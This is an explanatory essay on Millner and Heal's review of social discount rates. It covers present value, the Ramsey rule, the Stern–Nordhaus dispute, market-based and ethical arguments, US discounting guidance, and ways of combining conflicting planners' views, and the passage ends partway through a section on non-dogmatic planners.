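# Millner and Heal on market-based and ethical social discount rates

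## What is a social discount rate, and why did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about it?

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which the social value of a small extra amount of consumption falls as it moves further into the future. Governments use it to compare costs and benefits that arrive at different times when they decide on a railway, a sea wall, a nuclear waste store or a limit on carbon emissions. The choice of rate matters little if the benefits arrive within a few years, but if they arrive over a century it can matter more than anything engineers or climate scientists measure. Economists have disagreed for decades about how to choose it. Some base it on market interest rates and investment returns, while others derive it from an explicit ethical view about how much weight society should give to people who will live later.

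Antony Millner, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Geoffrey Heal, an economist at Columbia University, reviewed this disagreement and proposed a way to deal with it. Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, had surveyed the research that followed a famous British report on climate change, and Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, had modelled what happens when people with firm views on discounting admit that they may change their minds. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, argue first that market prices are a poor guide to the value of distant payoffs, even if markets work perfectly. They think ethical argument avoids this problem but leaves open questions on which reasonable people will continue to disagree. They therefore look for fair ways to combine the conflicting views, and find that most of these lead to very low rates for the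 far future. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, issued the paper in April 2021. Millner and Heal also circulated it that year as Working Paper 13-2021 of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. The *Journal of Economic Literature* published it in 2023, with an abstract that differs from the 2021 abstract only in punctuation (Millner and Heal, 2023).

### Present value and compounding

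Discounting reverses an interest calculation. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the simplest case, in which someone borrows £100 at 3% interest and must repay £103 a year later. At a 3% discount rate, £103 next year therefore has a present value of £100. A payoff of X that arrives in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the discount rate and t is the payoff's maturity. Economists usually adjust the amounts for inflation first, so the discount rate does not reflect rising prices.

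Because the division repeats every year, a small difference in r makes a large difference to present value over a long period. $1 million in 100 years is worth about $52,000 today at 3%, but only about $20,000 at 4%. The next table uses Stern's rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus's rate of 5.5%.

| Years until $1 million arrives | Present value at 1.4% | Present value at 5.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $870,000 | $585,000 | 1.5 |
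| 50 | $499,000 | $69,000 | 7 |
| 100 | $249,000 | $4,700 | 53 |
| 200 | $62,000 | $22 | about 2,800 |

Two officials who used these rates would disagree only moderately about the value of a road, but far more about preventing damage a century away. To prevent $1 million of flood damage in 100 years, the official using the lower rate would spend up to $249,000 now, while the other would spend no more than $4,700.

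### The Ramsey rule

Why should a dollar for a later person count for less than a dollar today? The standard answer gives two quite separate reasons, and the Ramsey rule adds them together:

social discount rate = δ + ηg

The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher whose 1928 paper on saving inspired it but does not contain the formula.

The first term, δ (delta), is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which wellbeing itself counts for less because it comes later. It applies even if future people are no richer than people today. A headache in 100 years counts for less than a quarter as much as an identical headache today if δ is 1.5%, and about 90% as much if δ is 0.1%.

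The second term reflects the fact that an extra $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and it would remain even if δ were zero. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, later people will be richer, and an extra $100 will do less for them. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if η is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

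Millner and Heal offer a thought experiment for choosing η. Suppose you take a dollar from one person and give it to another who consumes half as much, but some of the dollar is lost along the way. The largest loss that would still leave the transfer worthwhile is a fraction 1 − 2^(−η) of the dollar. Someone who would tolerate a loss of at most 25 cents has an η of about 0.4, and someone who would tolerate 75 cents has an η of 2. So η also measures aversion to inequality, and economists commonly give it values between 1 and 4. In the standard model the same number governs attitudes to risk as well, a mathematical convenience with no deep ethical justification.

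The rule itself takes a few lines to derive. Imagine a planner, a decision-maker who ranks future paths of consumption by one ethical view, and suppose that this planner adds up wellbeing over time, multiplying wellbeing t years ahead by e^(−δt). An extra unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to the wellbeing of someone who already consumes c. If consumption grows steadily, then after t years it is e^(gt) times its present level, and an extra unit adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much wellbeing as it would today. Multiply the two factors and the extra unit is worth e^(−(δ + ηg)t) of a unit now, which is exactly what discounting at the rate δ + ηg means. (The formula supposes continuous compounding. At yearly compounding it is a close approximation.)

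If people expect their descendants to be poorer, g is negative, and so is ηg. With a small δ, the discount rate can then fall below zero, which would make a dollar worth more in the future than it is today.

When growth is uncertain, the Ramsey rule subtracts ½η²σ² from the discount rate, where σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. A planner who cannot be sure that later people will be rich has reason to save for them as a precaution. At the volatility Western economies have shown, this lowers the rate by only a fraction of a percentage point.

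Different ethical views can produce nearly the same rate. The British government's guidance for public projects sets δ at 1.5% and η at 1 and assumes growth of 2%, which gives a rate of 3.5% for payoffs within 30 years. Millner and Heal report that the economist Christian Gollier gives later wellbeing full weight by setting δ at zero, but sets η at 2 and gets a rate of 3.6%.

### The dispute over the Stern Review

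In October 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern delivered the Stern Review, a report on climate change commissioned by the British government. It recommended strong and immediate cuts in emissions, at a cost of about 1% of world output each year. Most earlier economic models had favoured cutting emissions slowly at first. William Nordhaus of Yale University had built the most influential of those models, and later won a Nobel prize for this work. He responded within weeks in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2006), starting a debate that is still not fully settled.

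Stern used a δ of roughly 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3% a year, which gives a rate of 1.4%. The near-zero δ follows from impartiality, the view that a person's date of birth is no better a reason for discounting their wellbeing than their place of birth. Stern kept δ slightly above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity will die out. Millner and Heal call the size of that allowance, and the assumption that it stays constant, somewhat arbitrary. Even a risk of 0.1% a year amounts to nearly a one-in-ten chance of extinction per century. An η of 1 means that a 1% rise in consumption counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one.

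Nordhaus used roughly 1.5% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 5.5%. Unlike Stern, Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that the model would reproduce actual savings rates and returns on capital, and objected that Stern's values reproduced neither. In a passage that *Debating Climate Economics* quotes, Nordhaus traced the Review's "radical revision" of climate economics to "an extreme assumption about discounting".

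Actual returns matter because of opportunity cost. Suppose a government spends $249,000 today on a measure that prevents $1 million of damage in 100 years. At Stern's rate, the measure just breaks even. If the government instead put the $249,000 in ordinary investments earning 5.5% a year, it would have about $53 million after 100 years. On this reasoning, a generation that cares about its descendants does better to invest the money and hand over the proceeds. This is a serious argument, and choosing a low δ does not rebut it. However, the argument depends on somebody actually investing the money, reinvesting it for a century and passing it to the people whom the damage would have hurt.

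Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about both δ and ηg. Their rates differ by 4.1 percentage points, of which pure time preference accounts for 1.4 and ηg, which is 1.3% for Stern and 4% for Nordhaus, accounts for 2.7. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and changed nothing else, his rate would have dropped only to 4.1%, and the $1 million in 100 years would have been worth $18,000, still far less than $249,000. Much of the gap therefore reflects how rich each economist expected later people to be (after a century, about 3.6 times as rich as today for Stern and about 7 times for Nordhaus) and how much each thought that wealth should reduce later people's claim on the present. Nordhaus used the more egalitarian value of η, but a strong aversion to inequality is a reason to do less for later people when they are the richer ones.

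Other economists quickly saw that the disagreement was only partly about the climate. Responding to the Review, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) described its ethical framework as standard in modern economics, but concluded that its call for immediate action followed much more from Stern's views on fairness between generations than from new facts about the climate.

Stern has not accepted that the disagreement is only about parameters. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* (2014), he argued that many discussions of the subject had misapplied standard discounting, partly because they neglected how large the damage might be and partly because they overlooked problems with the information in markets. His point about size has force because the Ramsey rule takes growth as given and values marginal projects, which are too small to change prices or the path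 of the economy. If unchecked warming could slow or reverse growth, then g depends on the policy being evaluated, and an economist who fixes the discount rate in advance ignores part of the danger.

The choice of rate has also affected American policy. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the US government estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $42 under Barack Obama, $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. Cato attributes much of the variation to different discount rates. The first Trump administration also lowered its estimate by leaving out damage outside the United States.

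### Descriptive and prescriptive

Economists call Nordhaus's way of choosing the rate descriptive, because it starts from how people actually save and invest, and Stern's prescriptive, because it starts from how society ought to treat future people. Another pair of labels, "positive" and "normative", makes nearly the same distinction. These words suggest that Nordhaus reports facts while Stern brings in values, which gives Nordhaus an obvious advantage in a dispute among social scientists. Millner and Heal reject the second pair as "highly misleading", and their reasons apply to the first pair too.

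Even the supposedly factual approach, using a market interest rate as the social discount rate, requires value judgments. A market interest rate reflects the terms on which people trade present for future consumption. A government that uses it as a social discount rate must also assume that those terms show what society should value, which price data can't establish. It also has to decide how to weigh gains to some people against losses to others. If a dam would bring landowners $2 million and cost tenant farmers $1 million, it passes the usual test in cost-benefit analysis, the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, because the landowners could compensate the farmers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Many people would accept that test, but doing so means taking a position on fairness.

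Nordhaus's calibration also leaves an ethical choice open, because the return on capital fixes only the sum δ + ηg. With growth at 2%, a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 give 5.5%, and so do a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7. But if growth slowed to 1%, the first pair would give a rate of 3.5% and the second 2.8%, and a payoff a century away would be worth nearly twice as much today at the lower rate.

The ethical approach relies on data throughout. Its users need a forecast of growth, which often affects the final rate more than δ does. Some also estimate η from experiments on risk-taking or from the aversion to inequality implicit in income tax schedules. Millner and Heal suggest that the real difference between the two camps is how seriously each takes the reasons for doubting that market prices measure social value.

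## Why can neither market prices nor ethical argument settle the rate?

### The case for market rates

Suppose people can trade claims to a dollar at every future date, in markets too competitive for any one trader to move the price. If a claim to a dollar in ten years costs 70 cents, people who value it at more than that will buy, and people who value it at less will sell. They stop when one more claim is worth 70 cents to each of them. Patient people end up with far more savings than impatient ones, but at the margin everyone makes the same trade-off between now and ten years from now, equivalent to a discount rate of about 3.6% a year. Firms invest until their last project earns the same 3.6%, so this is also the rate that public money could earn elsewhere.

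Caplin and Leahy (2023) conclude in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate* that if a small project earns more than the market rate, the government can share out the costs and gains so that everyone is better off. If it earns less, it destroys resources and somebody has to lose. This rule holds however much weight the government gives to each citizen, so it appeals to economists who would rather not take sides on ethics.

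Even on these terms, there is no single market rate. The yield on inflation-protected government bonds almost always varies with maturity. The rate should also depend on a project's risk, and be lower for a project that works like insurance, with its largest payoffs in bad times, than for one that adds to the risks people already face because its largest payoffs come in good times. The standard formula adds βησ² to the risk-free rate, where σ² is the variance of consumption growth and β measures how closely the project's payoffs follow consumption. Millner and Heal know of only one country, France, that has tried setting rates project by project in this way.

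House prices are rare evidence of how markets value the very distant future. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home outright, as a freehold, or on a lease of up to 999 years. The difference in price between a freehold and a 100-year lease on a similar property shows what buyers will pay today for its use more than a century from now. Stefano Giglio and colleagues inferred from such differences a discount rate of about 2.6% for those distant years, although housing earns about 6% a year on average. An official who applied a flat 6% would therefore undervalue distant payoffs even by market standards.

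### What American guidance says now

The United States government has mostly used flat rates. In 2003, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use 3% and 7% in Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. According to the Cato Institute, the 3% came from the average real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds between 1973 and 2003. The 7% was meant to represent the average return on risky capital. Cordes (2026) recounts that OMB used 10% until 1992.

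Using two discount rates, 3% and 7%, is a crude way to allow for risk. With an η of 2 and consumption growth that varies by 3.6 percentage points a year, the standard formula adds only about a quarter of a point for a project that moves one-for-one with the economy, compared with the 4-point gap between the two rates. Part of this mismatch may come from the formula, which explains actual returns on shares poorly, but neither the formula nor the market supports one risky rate for every project.

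In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with a default of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft, as Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The new default was lower for later years, falling from 2.0% for years up to 2079 to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172, according to Bergeson and Hutton. Blomquist reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of the experts whom the government had asked to review the revision thought the changes to discounting ill-advised.

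It lasted little more than a year before Donald Trump ordered OMB in January 2025 to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Some experts doubt that an order is enough, and EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* cites their argument, which is based on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. OMB still publishes new discount rates each year under a different circular, A-94, but OMB (2026) states that these do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. The guidance for regulations is therefore back to 3% and 7%. Preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth $52,000 today at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%. At a constant 2% it would be worth $138,000.

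### Objections that hold even in perfect markets

A government could fix these problems by reading market prices more carefully. Millner and Heal's deeper objections are about whether even perfect prices measure what society should value.

People decide how much to save by looking ahead, but they may also care about how they lived in the past. Caplin and Leahy based an objection on this in 2004. Suppose that a woman of 40 gives her wellbeing at 70 a weight of 0.6, against 1 for her wellbeing now. When she reaches 70, she gives the present a weight of 1 and her life at 40 a weight of 0.6. Her savings reflect only the first view, because at 70 she can no longer change what she saved at 40. A planner who counts both views equally gives each age a weight of 1.6, and so has no pure time preference, although the market shows plenty of it. The woman is not weak-willed and carries out every plan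 she makes, but at 70 she would still prefer to have saved more at 40.

Nobody can observe how much weight people give to the past, because no choice depends on it. If the woman at 70 gave her life at 40 a weight of 1.67, her two views would agree and the market rate would remain valid. Caplin and Leahy find that weight strange, because memories fade and the present is usually more vivid. They are probably right, but market data can't confirm this psychological judgment.

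The people most affected by a payoff in 100 years cannot trade today. Millner and Heal accept that today's prices still reflect concern for everyone to come, because parents care about their children, who will care about theirs. But they show that this does not settle the rate. Suppose each generation gives its children's wellbeing a weight of 0.5, against 1 for its own consumption. A planner who counts only the living will use the same 0.5. But if the planner also gives the children's wellbeing a direct weight of 0.3, the next generation counts for 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. With generations 30 years apart, pure time preference falls from about 2.3% a year to about 0.7%.

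In general, if parents give their children's wellbeing a weight β and the planner also gives every generation some direct weight, each generation counts for more than β times the one before, so the planner is always more patient than the market. This counts children twice, once through their parents and once for themselves, which one may object to, but without the direct weight their wellbeing would matter only as far as somebody else cares about it. Millner and Heal call this "a kind of 'tyranny of the present'". Their model does not determine how large the direct weight should be, and we cannot infer it from prices.

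Caplin and Leahy accept that future people would choose a lower rate but deny that this justifies projects with low returns. Suppose a project takes $100 from parents and gives their children $130 twenty years later, while ordinary investments would turn $100 into $150. The government can instead let the parents invest the $100, then take $130 from them in old age and give it to the children. The children still get $130, and the parents keep $20. Over a century, the government would need a chain of such transfers, each from an older generation to a younger one. Caplin and Leahy find the same result when they add altruism.

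This is the best reply defenders of market rates have, and it works wherever governments can make the transfers, but they may not be able to. Caplin and Leahy admit that transfers can be costly, and that a government may be unable to bind its successors to make them, although it may be able to commit itself to a project. A finished sea wall, for example, is much harder to undo than a promise to tax pensioners in 2080. Caplin and Leahy also leave out pollution and other harms that markets do not price. They think only the argument about past consumption withstands the reply, because no government can transfer money from a woman of 70 to the same woman at 40. They also find that counting people who are too poor to borrow, another group absent from markets, would raise the average rate rather than lower it, because these people value money now more than the market rate implies.

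Prices also reflect both people's tastes and their beliefs, some of which are wrong. Millner and Heal cite a study by Christopher Severen and colleagues, who found that American farmland prices respond more to climate forecasts in counties where more people believe the climate is warming. In counties where many people doubt this, land that warming will harm is probably overpriced. A planner can respect people's tastes without adopting their mistaken beliefs. But this evidence is about land prices, and it doesn't show whether mistaken beliefs make interest rates too high or too low.

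### Missing markets and the carbon tax

Real markets are also incomplete. The longest government bonds usually run for about 30 years, so there is no market price for a safe dollar in 2150. Even if a government sold 200-year bonds, their price would include the risk that the country might default or cease to exist. The leasehold prices help only a little, because housing is also risky. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change says of the argument from forgone returns that no safe assets last as long as the effects of climate change, "so the arbitrage argument cannot be applied".

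Pollution causes a subtler problem. Suppose factories earn investors 5% a year but emit carbon dioxide that does other people damage worth 20% of what the factories produce. While the damage goes untaxed, people actually trade present for future consumption at 5%. A tax equal to the damage would cut the private return to 4%, before allowing for any change in how much people invest. The discount rate would fall with it.

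To choose that tax, the government needs to know how much future warming will hurt people and how much weight to give that harm. It can't learn this from today's prices, because the market price of warming is zero. It also can't work backwards from the 5%, because each date gives only one equation linking the return on capital to δ, η, growth and climate damage, and at least three of these are unknown. Economists get around this by assuming simple formulas and fitting them to past data. Millner and Heal accept this as common practice but expect it to introduce errors. They also acknowledge that if the government can't or won't tax emissions, the observed 5% remains the right measure of how consumers value small changes on the path the economy is actually following.

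### Do forgone returns still matter?

A defender of market rates can argue from what money can earn, without relying on any claim about what prices mean. A planner might reject market rates on ethical grounds but be able to borrow and lend in perfect markets. Suppose a project costs $100 and pays $160 in 20 years, while $100 invested in the market would grow to $150. The planner can borrow the $100, repay $150 and have $10 left for whichever generation seems most deserving. So it seems that a planner with any ethical view should accept projects that make money at market prices and reject those that lose it.

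Millner and Heal accept much of the argument for judging projects by market prices, but object that it lets the planner rearrange the whole economy's consumption without changing prices, which is impossible. When they allow only small rearrangements, a project that makes money at market prices still passes, but one that loses money may pass too, so market value is a sufficient test but not a necessary one.

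The second half of that result depends on an odd feature of their model. The planner may redistribute more consumption when the project is larger, and none when there is no project. A project with a negative market value can therefore pass because it brings permission to redistribute. If the planner could make the same transfers without the project, market value alone would decide, as Caplin and Leahy argue. So the dispute is largely about which transfers governments can make. A government can't sell the benefits of a stable climate in 2125 and spend the proceeds today, and it has no reliable way to invest money now for the people who would otherwise suffer.

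The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher examined four reasons for tying discount rates to interest rates and rejected three. In *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (2024), he objects to the argument from forgone returns because interest rates measure what investors earn but not how their investments affect everyone else. A coal plant that pays its owners 5% may leave future people worse off.

Kelleher defends Nordhaus's reason for using observed interest rates. Philosophers usually read Nordhaus's model as a ranking of possible futures by how good they are, and object that we cannot learn what is good from interest rates. Kelleher thinks they have misread it. On his reading, Nordhaus wants to find the path the economy would follow if present and future people could bargain over pollution, with the present generation initially entitled to pollute as much as it likes. Future people would pay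 present people to emit less, until no further deal could benefit both sides. The formula containing δ and η is only a mathematical device for finding this path, and observed interest rates help to set its numbers. The model then produces the tax and the interest rates that would hold on the efficient path.

If Kelleher is right, Nordhaus has a coherent reason to consult interest rates and a way to avoid the carbon-tax problem. But the method assumes that the same formula describes both today's inefficient economy and the efficient one. It also still requires an ethical decision, now about who owns the atmosphere. Kelleher points out that Nordhaus never really defends starting from the existing distribution of wealth between generations. Nordhaus also recommends the tax without the payments that future people would make to present people under the bargain.

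### Impartiality and its costs

A planner who turns to ethics instead has to choose δ first. The argument for zero is that a planner should be impartial between people whenever they live, which is also the principle behind Stern's near-zero value. Ramsey called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible", and the philosopher John Rawls and the economists Arthur Pigou and Robert Solow also thought zero was the only defensible value. At a δ of 1.5%, a person's wellbeing in 300 years counts for about 1% of the same wellbeing today, and it is hard to think of anything about that person that would justify the difference.

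Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn, whom the Cato Institute cites, reply that people rightly care more about their own children than about strangers, and may care less about more distant descendants. This is a reasonable account of what individuals owe their families, but it is less convincing as a rule for governments, which we expect not to favour officials' relatives. Another complaint is that a δ of zero overrides the preferences of people now alive. Millner and Heal answer that how people behave doesn't settle how a society ought to decide, though they recognise that this won't persuade someone who equates the social good with the preferences of the living.

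The mathematical objection starts from the difficulty of adding up wellbeing over an infinite future. A path that gives every generation one unit of wellbeing has an infinite total, and so does a path that gives every generation two, so their totals cannot show which is better. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no ranking of all infinite paths can meet three conditions together: it prefers a path that is better for some generation and worse for none, it ranks a path the same if a finite number of generations swap places, and it does not change abruptly when wellbeing changes very slightly. An impartial planner therefore has to give something up, such as the ability to compare every pair of paths.

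Humanity will not last forever, and with a finite future the problem disappears. Millner and Heal respond that the ranking may then depend heavily on the assumed final date, which nobody knows. But a planner can allow for an unknown date by weighting each year by the chance that people will still be alive, which is what Stern's 0.1% was for. If that chance falls steadily, the total is finite and no generation counts for less merely because it comes later. Diamond's theorem shows that impartiality over an infinite future requires giving something else up, but it's a weak reason to choose a δ of 1.5%.

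The objection from excessive sacrifice is more troubling. Suppose a project requires the present generation to give up all its wellbeing and brings a tiny benefit to each of the next T generations. If δ is zero, the project is worthwhile when T is large enough. A very small positive δ does not help much, because a somewhat larger benefit leads to the same result. Kenneth Arrow thought this was a reason for a positive δ, and saw a conflict between universal morality and each person's right not to be merely a means to the welfare of others.

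Millner and Heal illustrate the sacrifice with a model in which a society lives entirely off its wealth. With a return of 5%, η at 2 and δ at zero, they report a savings rate of 97.6% and call it "an excessively burdensome prescription". The figure is correct but misleading, because it is a share of total wealth, not income. A society that starts the year with $1 million, including $47,600 of interest just received, would consume $24,100 and keep the rest. It would save about 49% of its income, which is still a heavy burden.

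The 2021 paper also misprints the formula. The share of wealth saved should be

s = (1 + r)^(−(η−1)/η) × (1 + δ)^(−1/η)

whereas the paper has −η as the last exponent (and, in defining s, divides by consumption where it should divide by wealth). With δ at zero the slip makes no difference. With δ at 1.5%, the printed version would have the society running down its wealth, while the correct one has it saving about 34% of income.

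| δ | η | Share of income saved at a 5% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 49% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 34% |
| 0 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

The objection is strong for the last row, which uses Stern's values. As δ approaches zero with η at 1, every generation saves nearly everything, and the consumption it saves for is always postponed. But raising η from 2 to 3 reduces the sacrifice about as much as raising δ from zero to 1.5%. Someone who finds the sacrifice excessive can therefore keep δ at zero and give more weight to inequality, since the generations making the sacrifice are poorer than those who benefit.

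### Choosing η

That makes the choice of η very important, and the methods for choosing it are inadequate. In the lossy-transfer test, someone who accepts a 75-cent loss, and so has an η of 2, must also accept a loss of up to 94 cents if the recipient is a quarter as rich instead of half. Many people who felt sure of the first answer will hesitate at the second. Economists assume η is constant mainly because it simplifies the mathematics, and Millner and Heal regard that assumption as essentially arbitrary ethically.

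Evidence from tax schedules and experiments doesn't settle the choice of η, because η has to represent several attitudes at once. A person could be cautious with money but indifferent to inequality, or care more about inequality among people alive today than between generations. With δ at zero and growth at 2%, the values of η in common use, from 1 to 4, give discount rates from 2% to 8%. Preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth $138,000 today at 2%, but about $450 at 8%. Two planners who agree completely that future people matter as much as we do can therefore differ by a factor of 300 over how much to spend on preventing that damage.

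## How do Millner and Heal combine conflicting views, and does it work?

### How far apart the experts are

Economists who study discounting do hold views this far apart. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) report a survey they sent in 2014 to 627 people who had published on the subject in leading economics journals. They asked each person to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect later generations, and to give single long-term figures for δ, η, growth and the social discount rate. They received numerical answers from 185 people.

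| | Lowest | Most common | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 8% |
| η | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.35 | 5 |
| Recommended discount rate | 0 | 2% | 2% | 2.3% | 10% |

To show what these answers imply, Millner and Heal assume 2% growth and compare two extreme respondents. One chose zero for both δ and η, and so would value $1 million in 100 years at $1 million today. The other chose a δ of 6% and an η of 4, and would value it at $2, so their valuations differ by a factor of 500,000.

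That figure overstates the practical disagreement. The second respondent's choices imply a rate of 14%, but nobody in the survey recommended more than 10% when asked for a rate directly. At 10% the payoff is worth $73, so the direct answers still differ by a factor of about 14,000. Most respondents were much closer together. Drupp and colleagues found that 92% would be comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, and that more than three quarters would accept 2%. The respondents' own figures for δ, η and growth give a median rate of 3% under the Ramsey rule, one percentage point above the median they recommended. Many explained that they had allowed for uncertainty or for the growing scarcity of natural goods. Millner and Heal's models take only δ and η from the survey, so they leave out some of these experts' reasons for choosing lower rates.

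Millner and Heal doubt that anyone can settle the dispute over a δ of zero by working out who is right, because equally thoughtful economists stand on each side. They find it hard to believe that any of these economists made an elementary mistake, and think it more likely that each struck a different balance between duties to others and to oneself. They take from the economist Amartya Sen the idea that careful scrutiny can eliminate many ethical theories and still leave several that conflict.

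The question of which discount rate to use may still have a right answer even though thoughtful people disagree about it, since they have often disagreed when one side was wrong. But a government has to choose a rate before the dispute ends, which is reason enough to look for a fair procedure. Any such procedure involves value judgments, above all about whose views to count and how much weight to give them.

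### Averaging the planners

The simplest procedure treats each view as a planner and takes a weighted average of the planners' valuations. Suppose two equally weighted planners differ only in δ, which is 1% for one and 5% for the other. The group's weight on wellbeing t years ahead is then the average of e^(−0.01t) and e^(−0.05t). The combined δ is the constant yearly rate that would produce the same weight.

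| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average | Combined δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.80% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.13% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.68% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

The combined δ starts at 3% and falls towards 1%. The impatient planner gives almost no weight to wellbeing a century away, so 98% of the group's total weight on it comes from the patient planner. That total is about half the weight the patient planner alone would give, and the halving adds less to the average annual rate as the period gets longer. Martin Weitzman reached a similar result in 1998 by averaging discount factors, in an analysis Millner and Heal call prescient but informal.

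The combined δ can fall slowly. If the most patient planner has a share w of the total weight, the combined δ after t years can exceed that planner's δ by as much as ln(1/w)/t. For one planner among 173, that is about 5 percentage points at 100 years and still 1 point at 500. The long-run limit is therefore a poor guide to the next century unless patient views are common. They are common in the survey, where 38% of respondents chose a δ of 0.1% or less. With equal weights, the combined δ at 100 years would therefore be at most about 1.1%.

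When Millner and Heal apply this method to the survey, however, they weight each respondent in proportion to δ rather than equally. They do this because a steady stream of wellbeing that lasts forever has a total value of 1/δ, which is 1,000 for a planner at 0.1% and 20 for one at 5%. Without a correction, patient planners would dominate any comparison of whole futures. But the correction gives no weight to anyone with a δ of zero, the most common answer in the survey and one that Millner and Heal treat as reasonable. It also slows the fall in the combined rate. With planners at 1% and 5%, the combined δ is 2.70% at 100 years and 1.90% at 200 years, compared with 1.68% and 1.35% with equal weights. To avoid choosing one set of weights, Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique proposed judging each path by whichever plausible weights make it look worst.

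Disagreement about η works in much the same way. If consumption grows, a planner with a low η discounts gains to richer future people less, and so has more influence at long maturities. The planners also need a common scale of wellbeing, and Millner and Heal concede that assuming one is not harmless. When planners differ about η, measuring consumption in dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes how much each planner counts, unless somebody adjusts the weights.

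The 2021 paper's formulas mistakenly average δ and η separately, which is correct only if planners' views on the two are unrelated. Suppose one planner has a δ of zero and an η of 2, and another has a δ of 3% and an η of 0.5. At 2% growth both want a discount rate of 4%, so any average of their valuations must also give 4%. The formulas instead converge on the lower δ and the lower η, which gives a long-run rate of 1%. The text beside the formulas correctly gives the limit as the lowest total rate that any planner favours. The mistake probably has little effect on the paper's chart of the survey data, because Millner found no significant correlation between respondents' δ and η.

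### Committees that cannot bind their successors

A combined δ that falls with maturity makes plans unstable. Suppose society could give up one unit of wellbeing in year 100 to gain 1.02 units in year 101. The two planners would approve this today, because they discount between those two years at about 1.1%. When year 100 arrives, a new pair with the same views and equal weights will discount the coming year at about 3%, so they will refuse.

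The new pair could keep to the old plan by changing the weights. If the impatient planner's share fell from a half today to about 2% in year 100, the group would still want what it wanted at the start. Millner and Heal defend such shifting weights for a fixed group of people planning together, but find them less convincing for successive generations, each of which decides by the views of its own members. They conclude that it is too demanding to expect groups separated by centuries to agree, and that an official assessing a marginal project can use the rates that apply at the time. That seems right for a sea wall that is built once, but it is less reassuring for a nuclear waste store, which today's group might approve on the assumption that later groups will pay for its upkeep.

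For larger policies, each committee must predict what later ones will do. Millner and Heal model a series of committees that each choose consumption for only one period. With η at 1, the outcome is the same as under a single planner whose δ is the weighted harmonic mean of the members' values. If two members have values of 1% and 5% and equal weights, that mean is 1.67%. If their weights are instead proportional to their δ, it is 3%, the ordinary average. Each committee would prefer a different path but knows that its successors would abandon that path.

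If the members vote on consumption instead, and foresee how later committees will vote, the member with the median δ decides. A majority always prefers this to the averaging committee's outcome, because that outcome corresponds to some single δ and the median beats any other value in a head-to-head vote. Voting can also do better by the averaging committee's own measure. With weights proportional to δ, it does so whenever the median lies between the harmonic mean and the ordinary mean, as it does in the survey. For the survey's respondents, voting would lower the effective δ from the mean of 1.1% to the median of 0.5%.

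### Counting the views of future generations

Another way to get stable plans is to count the views of later generations from the start. Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke proposed a condition they call intergenerational Pareto, which requires the planner to prefer one path to another if everyone in the present and all future generations does. They also require the planner to use a constant δ.

A planner who gives later people some direct weight is more patient than the people themselves, as in the earlier case of parents and children.

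If individuals also disagree about η, or about anything else that affects how consumption translates into wellbeing, the planner must include each person's measure of wellbeing in the total. The weights on these measures must all fall at the same constant rate. If someone has a δ of 1%, the weight on their measure cannot fall by more than 1% a year, because future people with the same view can only add to it. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so the planner's δ must be lower than the lowest individual δ.

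The strength of this result depends on its assumptions. Feng and Ke's condition alone would allow a planner to count only the views of people now alive, but requiring a constant δ rules this out. The model also assumes that every generation has the same mix of views. If all individuals measured wellbeing in exactly the same way, the planner's δ would only have to be below the highest individual value. With planners at 1% and 5%, even a tiny difference in their measures therefore lowers the ceiling from 5% to 1%. Because the lowest δ in the survey is zero, applying the condition to the survey would require a negative δ, which gives later wellbeing more weight than present wellbeing. Many people who favour impartiality would reject that.

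### Planners who may change their minds

The methods so far give the decision to a committee or a higher planner. Millner instead leaves each planner in charge, but asks all of them to admit that they may change their minds. A non-dogmatic planner values the future partly by the views they may later hold. *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, a 2018 draft of this work, explains the mechanism with two planners.

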